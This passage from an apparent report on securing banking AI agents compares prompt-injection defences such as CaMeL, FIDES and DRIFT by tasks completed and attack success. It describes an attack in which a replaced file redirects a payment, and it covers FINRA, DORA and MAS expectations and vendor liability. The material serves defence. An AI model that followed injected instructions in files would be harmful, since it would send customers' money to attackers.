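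| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 37.8% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

CaMeL completed no tasks because it could not change its program after starting. Progent stopped permitting the right tools as tasks grew longer. DRIFT also plans ahead but can approve changes to its plan, and it kept more than half of the undefended agent's success rate. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which excluded the approvals that a bank would probably use to let an agent depart from its plan.

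The designers reply that better models reduce the loss. With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of AgentDojo's tasks than the basic agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16 points more on OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that the loss from their multi-agent version tended to shrink as models improved. A stronger model writes better plans, but it cannot base a plan on a document it has not yet read, so this reply is more convincing for routine payments than for disputes.

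Garby and colleagues propose controlled exceptions, called endorsements, which their agent may write into its plan before it reads any untrusted data. An endorsement could, for example, let the agent accept the payee named in one particular file. Endorsements raised the share of banking tasks completed from 62.5% to 75% with one model and from 54.2% to 64.6% with another. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

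No label can fix that request, because the customer has let whoever writes the file decide who gets paid. A bank could refuse such requests or ask her to confirm the payee once the agent has read the file. Either would be less convenient for her, but she would keep control over who gets her money.

The extra token use depends on how often the planning model runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the undefended agent's token use. The FIDES version added 29.6 times because it sent the full history back to the planning model at every step. A bank might therefore find strict planning practical for standing jobs such as monthly bills and leave open-ended enquiries to a read-only assistant.

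### What supervisors and industry bodies ask for

FINRA published its annual oversight report on 9 December 2025 to help firms with their compliance programmes. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA reminds firms that their existing regulatory obligations apply to generative AI, sets out expectations for testing and monitoring, and discusses the risks of AI agents for the first time. Deschamps Marquis, in *FINRA’s 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices*, says these risks include agents acting beyond the user's intention or disclosing sensitive data, and that FINRA encourages firms to set up supervision designed for agents.

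GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk, & Market Integrity* notes that FINRA's report is guidance and creates no new rules, but that FINRA's 2026 examinations will cover how firms manage AI and their vendors in practice. Ignoring one of the report's suggestions does not in itself break a rule, though a badly supervised agent could still put a firm in breach of existing ones. FINRA covers prompt injection by name in a separate explainer for member firms.

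The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage technology risks, test their systems, report major incidents and include certain terms in contracts with technology suppliers. These general duties would cover an attack that made an assistant leak account data, although DORA does not mention prompt injection.

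The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted in November 2025 on guidelines for managing AI risk at financial firms. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. FINOS describes prompt injection and its remedies in more detail than any of these regulators' texts, but its framework is voluntary.

Article 28 of DORA states that a financial firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its own obligations, so responsibility does not shift to the cloud provider when the provider's filter misses an attack. EU authorities have directly overseen the largest cloud providers since designating them as critical in November 2025, but this does not relieve the banks that use them of that responsibility. In the US, Financial Planning's *FINRA puts AI under microscope in latest regulatory oversight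 report* says brokerages should monitor their service providers' use of AI as well as their own.

If Google's filter missed J. Patel's payment reference, the bank would have to answer to its supervisor and normally deal with the customer's claim. Its contract with Google would determine whether it could recover any money from the company. The provider's documentation may not help the bank much if it includes a warning, as Microsoft's does, that the filter can miss attacks. A bank can negotiate for advance notice of filter changes, access to the filter's verdicts, and permission to run its own attacks against the service. Those terms would give it better evidence than the vendor assurances that most firms in the UK survey relied on.
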